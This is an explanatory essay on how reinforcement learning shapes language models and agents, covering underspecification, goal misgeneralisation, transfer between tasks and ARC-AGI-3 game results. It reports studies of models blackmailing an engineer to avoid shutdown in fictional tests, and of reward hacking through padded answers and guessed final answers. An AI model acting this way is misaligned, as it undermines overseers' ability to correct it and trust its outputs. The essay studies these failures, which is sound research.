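A model gets no reward for declining a task. If it has a 5% chance of guessing the right answer, a guess earns 0.05 on average and "I can't solve this" earns 0, so training favours the guess. The search stage in *Rufus-Air* also deducts 0.1 when an agent uses up its budget without giving an answer. For the instruction-following stage, the researchers removed some of the conversations in which the right response was to decline, to keep the model from refusing too often.

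Developers can reward a model for declining to answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) describes training in which "I don't know" is the only answer rewarded on unanswerable maths problems. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to decline and then either ask for the missing information or identify it. But both methods need someone to label the unanswerable questions in advance, so declining becomes another bounded task with an answer key.

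In the command-line stage of *Rufus-Air*, the agent's only tool runs commands, and a program tests the final state of the machine. Nobody can reply to questions, so an agent that stops to ask what the user meant uses up a step and gains nothing. Developers can train models to delegate, but the training environment must first include something that can take on the delegated work.

Training on checkable tasks does partly reward judging when work is finished, because an agent that stops too early fails the test. Over the search stage, the number of rollouts with more than 45 tool calls rose from 49 to 133, and the share of them that succeeded rose from 24% to 43%. The agent evidently learned something about when a long search is worthwhile. But it learned to stop when the verifier would accept the answer, and METR's maintainers have shown that such answers can fall far short of work that people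 will use.

These conclusions are inferred from the reward rule, not from measurements of behaviour. A model may have learned to ask and decline from human text or fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may leave those habits intact. The reward doesn't strengthen either habit, and it discourages declining.

### Many policies fit the same tasks

The reward also leaves open how an agent succeeds. Many different policies can pass the same training tasks and then behave differently elsewhere, which researchers call *underspecification*. The reward doesn't favor either of two policies that score equally in training, even if one of them fails on every new task. A common result is *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on something that correlates with success in training but not in general.

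For example, Chang and colleagues removed a quarter of the web-search questions, which an agent could answer either by searching or from memory. Both methods earn full reward on those questions, but only searching can answer a question about last week. The researchers also gave no positive reward unless the agent had made at least two successful tool calls. An agent can still run two pointless searches and then answer from memory, because the rule doesn't check whether the answer depends on the searches.

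Household robots have a similar problem with language. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reliably obeys "bring me a banana" but fails when asked for "a yellow curved fruit". If every training instruction names the object, an agent can succeed in training by matching words to objects, without understanding descriptions. The researchers trained a separate verifier to pick the best of several proposed actions, which raised average success on one set of unfamiliar tasks from 65% to 71%. Their agents learned by copying successful demonstrations, so underspecification also occurs outside reinforcement learning. When the policies that fit the training tasks have different goals, training can produce one that competently pursues a wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

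When several policies would earn the same reward, the starting model seems to have a large influence on which one training produces. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Only Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, so the difference may come from that earlier training as much as from the text each model first learned from.

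Cheng and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training keeps the strategies that work best on related training problems and suppresses the others, but it preserves the starting model's relative preferences among those it keeps. For a new problem $x'$, let $\mathcal{S}$ be the strategies that survive training, $\mathcal{M}$ the ones that would solve the problem, and $\pi_0$ the starting model's probabilities. After long training, the chance of picking a strategy that works is

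$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(\mathcal{M} \mid x') = \frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{M} \mid x')}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \mid x')}.$$

A hypothetical model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If training eliminates C and keeps A and B in the same ratio, the model's chance of solving a new problem rises from 80% to 100% when either A or B would work. The chance falls from 50% to 37.5% (0.3 divided by 0.8) when only B or C would work, and from 20% to zero when only C would. Training causes all three changes without teaching the model a new strategy.

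The researchers also looked for this narrowing in practice by comparing 16 answers per question from Qwen before and after training, on 240 questions. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet about one in eight answers after training used an approach that was missing from the 16 answers from before training. Those approaches may have been new, or just too rare to turn up in 16 tries.

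### Does skill in mathematics carry over to other subjects?

Mathematics is the usual test case, since its answers are easy to check and models have improved at it so much. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models with strong maths scores and found that most had failed to carry their gains into other subjects. To find out why, they trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on maths alone in two ways. One version imitated worked solutions from a larger model, and the other learned by reinforcement from the final answers. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

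| Benchmark | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

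Imitation produced nearly the same gains in maths but made the model worse at programming, instruction following and conversation, while reinforcement learning didn't lower scores on any of these benchmarks. Some of the improvement may be superficial, because the starting model hadn't been trained to follow instructions and its score of 10% could partly reflect answers in the wrong form. The later result with Gemma shows that reinforcement learning on maths doesn't always carry over this well.

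Smaller experiments suggest that training on other subjects helps a model's maths more than training on maths helps its other skills. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a model separately on data from four domains and found that all four improved its maths, while its logic and puzzle skills hardly changed without direct practice. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports that practice on algorithmic tasks raised a small model's results by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry.

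Results conflict on whether maths training helps with puzzles. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that maths training raised average puzzle scores from about 9% to between 21% and 24%, but made the models worse at coding. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), maths training helped with unfamiliar maths problems but did little for other subjects, and the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle. The two experiments used different models and puzzles, so both results may be right.

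All these tests have answer keys, so they show only how well skill carries over to a new subject when the goal is still stated and the answer can still be checked. Skill carries over unevenly even between these bounded tasks, so it probably doesn't carry over fully to open-ended ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, with those models' scores rising two to three times as fast as other models' scores. The three measures focus heavily on maths and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration even though a program scores it. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, which isn't how developers usually train them. Fast progress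 may therefore require training that resembles the test, as well as a verifier. However, the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so they could have missed a change.

### New ability or better odds?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to produce answers it could already give. They usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$.

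Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. In an invented benchmark of two problems, a model initially solves the first 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%, because before training it usually solved the second problem at least once in 256 attempts.

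In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better on several maths benchmarks when allowed few attempts, but their starting models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current training mostly preserves the range of problems a model can solve rather than extending it.

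Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts right answers reached by wrong reasoning. A model with hundreds of attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer may eventually guess it. When the researchers required the reasoning to be correct too, the trained models did better than the base models at every value of $k$. This weakens the evidence from maths that training narrows the range of approaches, but it doesn't rule out such narrowing.

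The 2026 experiments suggest that the answer depends on the task. Cheng and colleagues mostly found that training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the starting Qwen model rarely solved, maths training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. These gains don't prove that the model learned a new strategy, because training could have produced them by making a very rare strategy more common.

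Cai and colleagues targeted the groups in which every attempt fails. They identified problems that a model couldn't solve in 256 attempts, or could barely solve, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by half a point under ordinary training. A few demonstrations were enough to raise the limit, which suggests that it came from the missing signal rather than the models' capacity.

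The models were fairly small and their training runs were short, so the results may not apply to the leading systems of late 2026. How much the dispute matters also depends on the work. A mathematician with a proof checker can run a thousand attempts and keep the one that passes, so losing rare solutions is a serious drawback. Someone who asks an agent to improve a product has no program to pick the best of a thousand versions, so the quality of a typical attempt matters more.

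### Agents in unfamiliar environments

For agents, a new environment can be a bigger obstacle than a harder task. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in one simulated environment at a time and tested it in all five: a web shop, a question-answering task with search results, a crafting game, a household and a grid world.

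| Training environment | Gain there, in points | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA (search) | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household) | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

Skill carried over well to harder tasks within the same environment. Training only on the easy half of the shopping tasks raised success on the hard half from 17.4% to 77.5%. However, training in the grid world lowered the shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer between environments to differences in what knowledge each requires, how it presents information and which actions it allows. All five environments supply a goal and a score, so performance could fall further on open-ended goals.

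### Wider ranges of tasks

One remedy is to train on so many kinds of task that shortcuts stop working. In 2021 DeepMind built XLand, a generator of simulated 3D worlds and games, and trained agents on hundreds of thousands of different games. AdA, a 2023 agent trained in a larger version of XLand, could work out an unfamiliar task in a few minutes, about as fast as people. Both projects favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent, much as the filters for language models do now. The simulator supplied each goal and computed each reward, so AdA never practised choosing goals, even with 25 billion task variants.

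Developers now generate office tasks in a similar way. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, describes a system called WorkForge. An expert first outlines a workflow. A teacher, for example, might explain how to mark a test, group the mistakes and prepare explanations. The system collects real files that fit the workflow, extracts facts from them, and uses those facts to write a task and about 22 scoring criteria. WorkForge has produced 16,700 environments in 40 professional fields.

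The researchers had an agent attempt the tasks and fine-tuned models on its scored attempts, without reinforcement learning. One model with no previous training of this kind improved from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work products, and from 5.0 to 21.3 on APEX-Agents, which tests the use of workplace tools. A second model, which its developer had already trained this way, gained only 3.0 and 4.2 points. Ordinary agent training might therefore also have produced much of the first model's gain.

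Some of what the models learned was specific to the harness used in training. On a benchmark of long tasks run in the Claude Code harness, the version trained on examples from that harness scored 24.2, while the version trained on examples from another harness, OpenClaw, scored 16.1. On a different benchmark run in OpenClaw, the version trained on OpenClaw examples scored higher.

Both the number and the kind of training environments matter. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that skill carried over best from environments that present the agent with a lot of information and require complex planning. Breadth also helped in *Rufus-Air*, where practice on about 2,000 tool-use tasks in synthetic environments raised the score on a separate retail customer service test from 74.0% to 83.8%.

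### Rewards without an answer key

The other remedy is to reward work that has no single right answer. A *rubric* lists the conditions a good response should meet, and a language model acting as judge checks whether a given response meets them. In *Rufus-Air*, one condition is that a response must not recommend shellfish to a user who mentioned an allergy several turns earlier. A judge can usually check this condition, which no simple program can do reliably.

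Models can find new shortcuts to such rewards. When Chang and colleagues added optional conditions, about ten for each task, the model began to write long, repetitive answers that covered as many conditions as possible. They went back to required conditions and rewarded a response only if it met all of them. In the search stage, they had also given a small bonus for a final answer in the required format, but they removed it after the model learned to get it by guessing without searching.

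Judges are also inconsistent, and the advantage formula can magnify their errors. Suppose 15 of 16 answers get the same score and one gets 0.1 more for partial credit. The formula divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so that one answer's advantage is 3.75, the same as for a full success among 15 failures. Chang and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation in the search stage, and the model did better at every matched check on held-out questions.

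The last stage of the recipe uses a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. This stage raised the trained model's win rate in creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. But on another set of prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. This stage comes last because the longer a model trains on a reward it can exploit, the more it exploits it.

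Checking work with both programs and a judge may work better than using either alone. The WorkForge researchers selected three equally large sets of training examples, one using programs, one using a judge, and one using both. The model trained on the third set completed 11.4% of tasks on a hard benchmark, while the other two models each completed 4.8%. But a rubric covers only the qualities its writer thought of, and judges are even weaker on work such as research, where experts disagree about what is good.

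### Teaching reasons as well as cases

Training can also include reasons why one action is better than another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic on conduct instead of skill. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in three such scenarios, and then tried different training data. Most experiments used fine-tuning on written examples, though they report similar effects with reinforcement learning.

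The initial training set had about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, and the AI resisted the temptation in all of them. Training on these examples lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses in the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

The researchers then tried examples much less like the test, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice without using tools or acting on its own. Training on about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each response to follow Anthropic's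 written principles more closely. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate rose to 19%.

A plausible explanation is underspecification, meaning that more than one policy fits the training examples. A model can pass a set of blackmail scenarios by recognising that kind of story, and examples of good behaviour in such stories don't rule that policy out. Teaching the model reasons that apply equally to a copyright dispute and a shutdown threat makes that policy less likely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like cases, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

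## Working out what the goal is

If several policies fit the same training tasks, an agent may learn a goal its developers didn't intend. An agent that avoids this mistake still has to infer what someone wants from an open-ended request, or choose a goal itself if nobody has one in mind. By late 2026, the leading models could infer hidden goals in unfamiliar games more efficiently than a typical person. Researchers know much less about how well models choose their own goals.

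### When training teaches the wrong goal

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels generated by a program, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a route. Only reaching the coin earned a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent's skill at avoiding enemies and obstacles carried over, but it generally ignored the coin, which was the intended goal, and went on to the end of the level.

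During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, and going right is apparently easier to learn. The result is *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

A low score isn't enough to identify the problem, because an agent that has lost its skill also scores badly. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through a level:

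$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward $R$, averaged over the possible rewards, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is the path's probability under policies $d$ that aren't directed at any goal. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each possibility is before seeing the path. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. The larger value will probably be $p_{\text{dev}}$ if the agent keeps walking into a wall, and $p_{\text{agt}}$ if it dodges every enemy on the way to the wrong place.

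Scores can also make the failure look milder than it is. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59% of levels, but a program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels in this game greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the trained agent could then find it anywhere in a level. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, and this agent needed more variety. It kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. A developer who doesn't know which shortcut an agent has learned can't easily tell how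 much variety the training needs.

Other variants show different ways an agent's goal can differ from the intended one. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so this was a mistake only relative to the developer's intention. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still tended to collect all the keys, including the useless surplus, before it opened the remaining chests, because it had learned to treat keys as a goal rather than a means of opening chests.

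*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates these results to *emergent misalignment*, a more recent finding that fine-tuning a language model on narrow material, such as harmful advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas as well. The comparison is loose, since the reward in CoinRun was correct and the training levels contained nothing harmful. Also, nobody could tell the CoinRun agent to get the coin. A language model can read an instruction, which rules out many wrong goals, but only if someone has stated the right goal.

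### Intelligence as efficient learning

To test whether a system can discover an unstated goal, an evaluator needs tasks the system hasn't practised. This fits the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it already is. A chess program trained on millions of games may beat every human player and still be very slow to learn anything else.

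Chollet also designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on one of these puzzles and about 300 seconds on one from the successor set, ARC-AGI-2. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects that leading models have since had a lot of practice at both sets. If so, their scores would reveal little about how efficiently they learn. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code.

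### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. It published 25, keeps 55 for testing commercial models, and reserves 55 for a competition. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so speed doesn't matter. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They relied only on very basic ideas, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide.

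The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" but doesn't explain what counts as winning. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the game rewards. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical person needs $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

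$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

The score for a level is the square of the ratio of the person's action count to the model's, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try everything until something works. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the person. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 in a game of five levels. A model that completes only the first level of such a game, using three times as many actions as a person, scores about 0.7% for the game ($\tfrac{1}{15}\times\tfrac{1}{9}$).

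Such low scores were normal at first. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the best of the four leading models that the foundation tested at release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives slightly different figures, all also below 1%, based on an earlier scoring rule that compared models with the second-best of ten people.

The foundation's launch notice, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the human score at 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. So some untrained people can finish each game, but an average person wouldn't finish them all. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

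### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

The next models did no better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 of their recorded attempts at the public games. The foundation used AI coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand. It identified three common failures.

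The most common failure was noticing what an action did without seeing what it was for. In one game, the goal was to copy the pattern in the top left corner. Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth step that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern.

The models also mistook new games for existing ones such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and CoinRun. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks. A small visual resemblance was enough for a model to assume the other game's rules applied and waste moves testing them.

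Finally, a model could win a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that each click teleported its character. The first level tolerated this mistake, but the second required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

Only some of these are failures to find the goal. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 didn't work out what it was supposed to produce, whereas in the clicking game it was mostly wrong about the controls. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and act on it even when it was false, while GPT-5.5 often came up with the right idea but didn't commit to it. In a game based on reflections, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect but went on considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. These descriptions of GPT-5.5 come from separate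 runs in which the foundation prompted it to explain itself more fully, so it may have behaved differently in the scored runs.

### A right answer from the wrong rule

A false theory is harder to detect when there is no second level to test it on. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such theories using ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They asked OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for an answer and the rule behind it, and judged the rules by hand.

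The models received the puzzles as text, with a number for each colour. With programming tools, o3 solved 75.6% of them, while people in an earlier study solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or fitted the examples in a way the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% for people.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to list the least common numbers, sort them, and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the numbers are arbitrary labels for the colours, so relabelling the colours could make the rule fail.

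The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because people saw pictures and so had no numbers to sort. Nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts with text. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. When the models were given pictures, accuracy misled in the opposite direction, understating how often they found the intended rule. o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but the correct grid for only 29.2%. It often found the rule and then made mistakes in drawing the answer.

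Beger and colleagues didn't test newer models, so the 27% figure may no longer hold for the best ones. Anyone who judges an agent by its results alone can still miss that its theory of the task is false. Games with several levels offer some protection, because a false theory that works on one level is likely to fail on a later one.

### GPT-6 Astra and the importance of memory

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in the summer of 2026, from 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on July 9 to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on July 24 (ARC Prize, *Results*). A few days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that the harness had caused part of the earlier weakness.

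The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning, including its plans and insights, after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

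ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, using features that the model's developer supplies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the following scores on the 55 games for commercial models, after OpenAI released Astra in early September:

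| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning before each move hardly affected the score with the Provider Adapter, but greatly affected it with the Standard harness, presumably because the model had to reconstruct what it had forgotten. Even with reasoning switched off, the Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from a better record of the game. With the Standard harness, the score for no reasoning is double the score for low reasoning, perhaps because a model that can't reason privately does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

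The Standard score therefore measures both how well a model infers the goal and how well it takes notes. Taking notes is especially hard when the goal is unknown, because the model has to decide what to record before it knows what will matter. A detail that seems decorative on the first level may be needed to solve the fourth. An agent investigating why customers leave has the same problem.

Which score is better depends on the purpose. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Using that harness also lets ARC Prize compare companies' models on equal terms. The Provider Adapter is closer to how people use the models in products, and it compares them more fairly with the human testers, who could remember their own reasoning from one move to the next.

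On that comparison, Astra did better than people. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once the leading models have figured out how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, it had expected even a successful model to need much more exploration than a person. The comparison counts only actions, not thinking or expense. Astra's runs with the Provider Adapter cost more than $300 a game, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

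Other companies soon caught up. By late November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. Many smaller models remained far behind, even those that did well on the older puzzles. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.8% on the games, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% and 2.6%. Evidently, a model that can find a rule from examples can't always find a goal by experiment. However, the squared scoring exaggerates the difference. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also includes results from both harnesses.

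Practice on similar games may explain some of the rise. The foundation warned at the outset that a developer could train a model on many generated look-alike games, which would raise its score without making it better at anything else. The private games differ from the public ones partly to make this harder. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra covers how the model played but not how OpenAI trained it, so it doesn't rule out that such practice contributed.

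### Notation and tools that Astra made for itself

Astra's notes, which ARC Prize found unusually precise and dense, help explain why it did as well as it did with the Standard harness. It developed a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. In a game with coloured parts that grow and shrink, one line of notes listed a sequence of changes, such as extending part 8 to length 3 and then retracting part 10 to length 2. Another line gave the coordinates of the button for each operation. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July, including equations for reflections.

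Astra went further when ARC Prize tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then wrote others to handle combat and predict where moving patrols would go. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened, which is a direct way to detect false theories like those Opus 4.7 had got stuck on. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports scores of up to 97.4% on the public games with this approach. Those games are easier than the private ones, and human testers had neither code nor a notepad.

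Tools that a model improvises may suit such games better than ready-made ones. Tufa Labs won a mid-year prize in the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a 27-billion-parameter open model that wrote Python code as it played. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team found that its hand-built tools made the model play worse. Tufa Labs also won the final competition in December with a score of 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Open models can therefore do well at these games when someone designs a system for them, although such a score is weaker evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of work.

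### A hidden goal is still a fixed goal

ARC-AGI-3 removes the stated goal but keeps almost everything else that makes a task bounded. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games have a narrow format, predictable rules and closed-ended goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of artificial general intelligence.

Each game has exactly one correct definition of winning, because its designer wrote it into the program. The model gets confirmation of its guess about the goal whenever it finishes a level, usually within a few dozen moves, and it can try risky ideas without harming anyone. It can also rely on the game being winnable with the controls it has.

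A request like "make this product better" may have no hidden answer. The person who asked might not have decided what matters most, and two managers might disagree. An agent can discover part of what they want by reading old complaints, checking sales records or asking a well-chosen question, but somebody still has to decide part of the goal.

The results are still strong evidence against one explanation of the transfer gap, that models can act only on goals someone has spelled out. That explanation was reasonable given the scores in March, but by September the best model could enter an unfamiliar environment, form a theory of its goal, and apply that theory across several levels. Any remaining difficulty with unstated goals more likely comes from the goals being vague, disputed or slow to confirm.

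### Agents that choose their own goals

Sometimes there is no goal to find. A company might leave an agent running overnight and tell it to do something useful. The agent then has to decide what is worth doing, which it gets little practice at in training.

The experiment by Nachkov and colleagues, in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model kept writing calculators and number checkers, shows several ways this can go wrong. The agent worked in a loop of planning, writing code, running it and looking at the result. Before each run, the harness prompted it to propose a task, and it could refine or replace any task a user had supplied. Afterwards, it could save a summary to a file for later runs to read. The researchers judged its behaviour by observation and didn't score it.

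Much of the repetition came from poor record-keeping. The agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, or saved the result without the task, and then proposed the same task again in the next run. It produced the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to save the task, action and outcome together. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task sensibly, but it didn't save the advice and soon lost it.

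The agent's choice of tasks also depended heavily on the prompt. It didn't look through the files around it unless the prompt encouraged exploration, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. If a sentence of instructions can change the agent's interests, the agent is to some extent still carrying out its developer's goals.

The agent also had a weak grasp of its own place in the environment. It could read the file containing the program that ran it. When a user asked about "the program modeling an agent", it found the file and used the list of upcoming requests there to predict the next one correctly. But it failed when asked about itself, apparently because it didn't connect the code with itself. This matters for choosing goals because an agent that doesn't know which program it is can't easily work out what it is able to do.

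Nachkov and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to training, since the model had probably never practised generating tasks. They see no reason why reinforcement learning couldn't teach a model to explore and to choose tasks that build towards a larger aim. But a developer would need a way to reward a good choice of task.

Stronger models choose more ambitious projects. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six leading models of the time a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them they could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles and carried its closing note from each cycle into the next.

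In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In one run, o3 started with ant colonies and went on to design a search algorithm that marks bad routes with "negative pheromones". It wrote a program to test the idea but could not run it, so it traced through the code and found four bugs. In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its own notes. In the remaining seven runs, the agent mostly wrote philosophy about its own nature.

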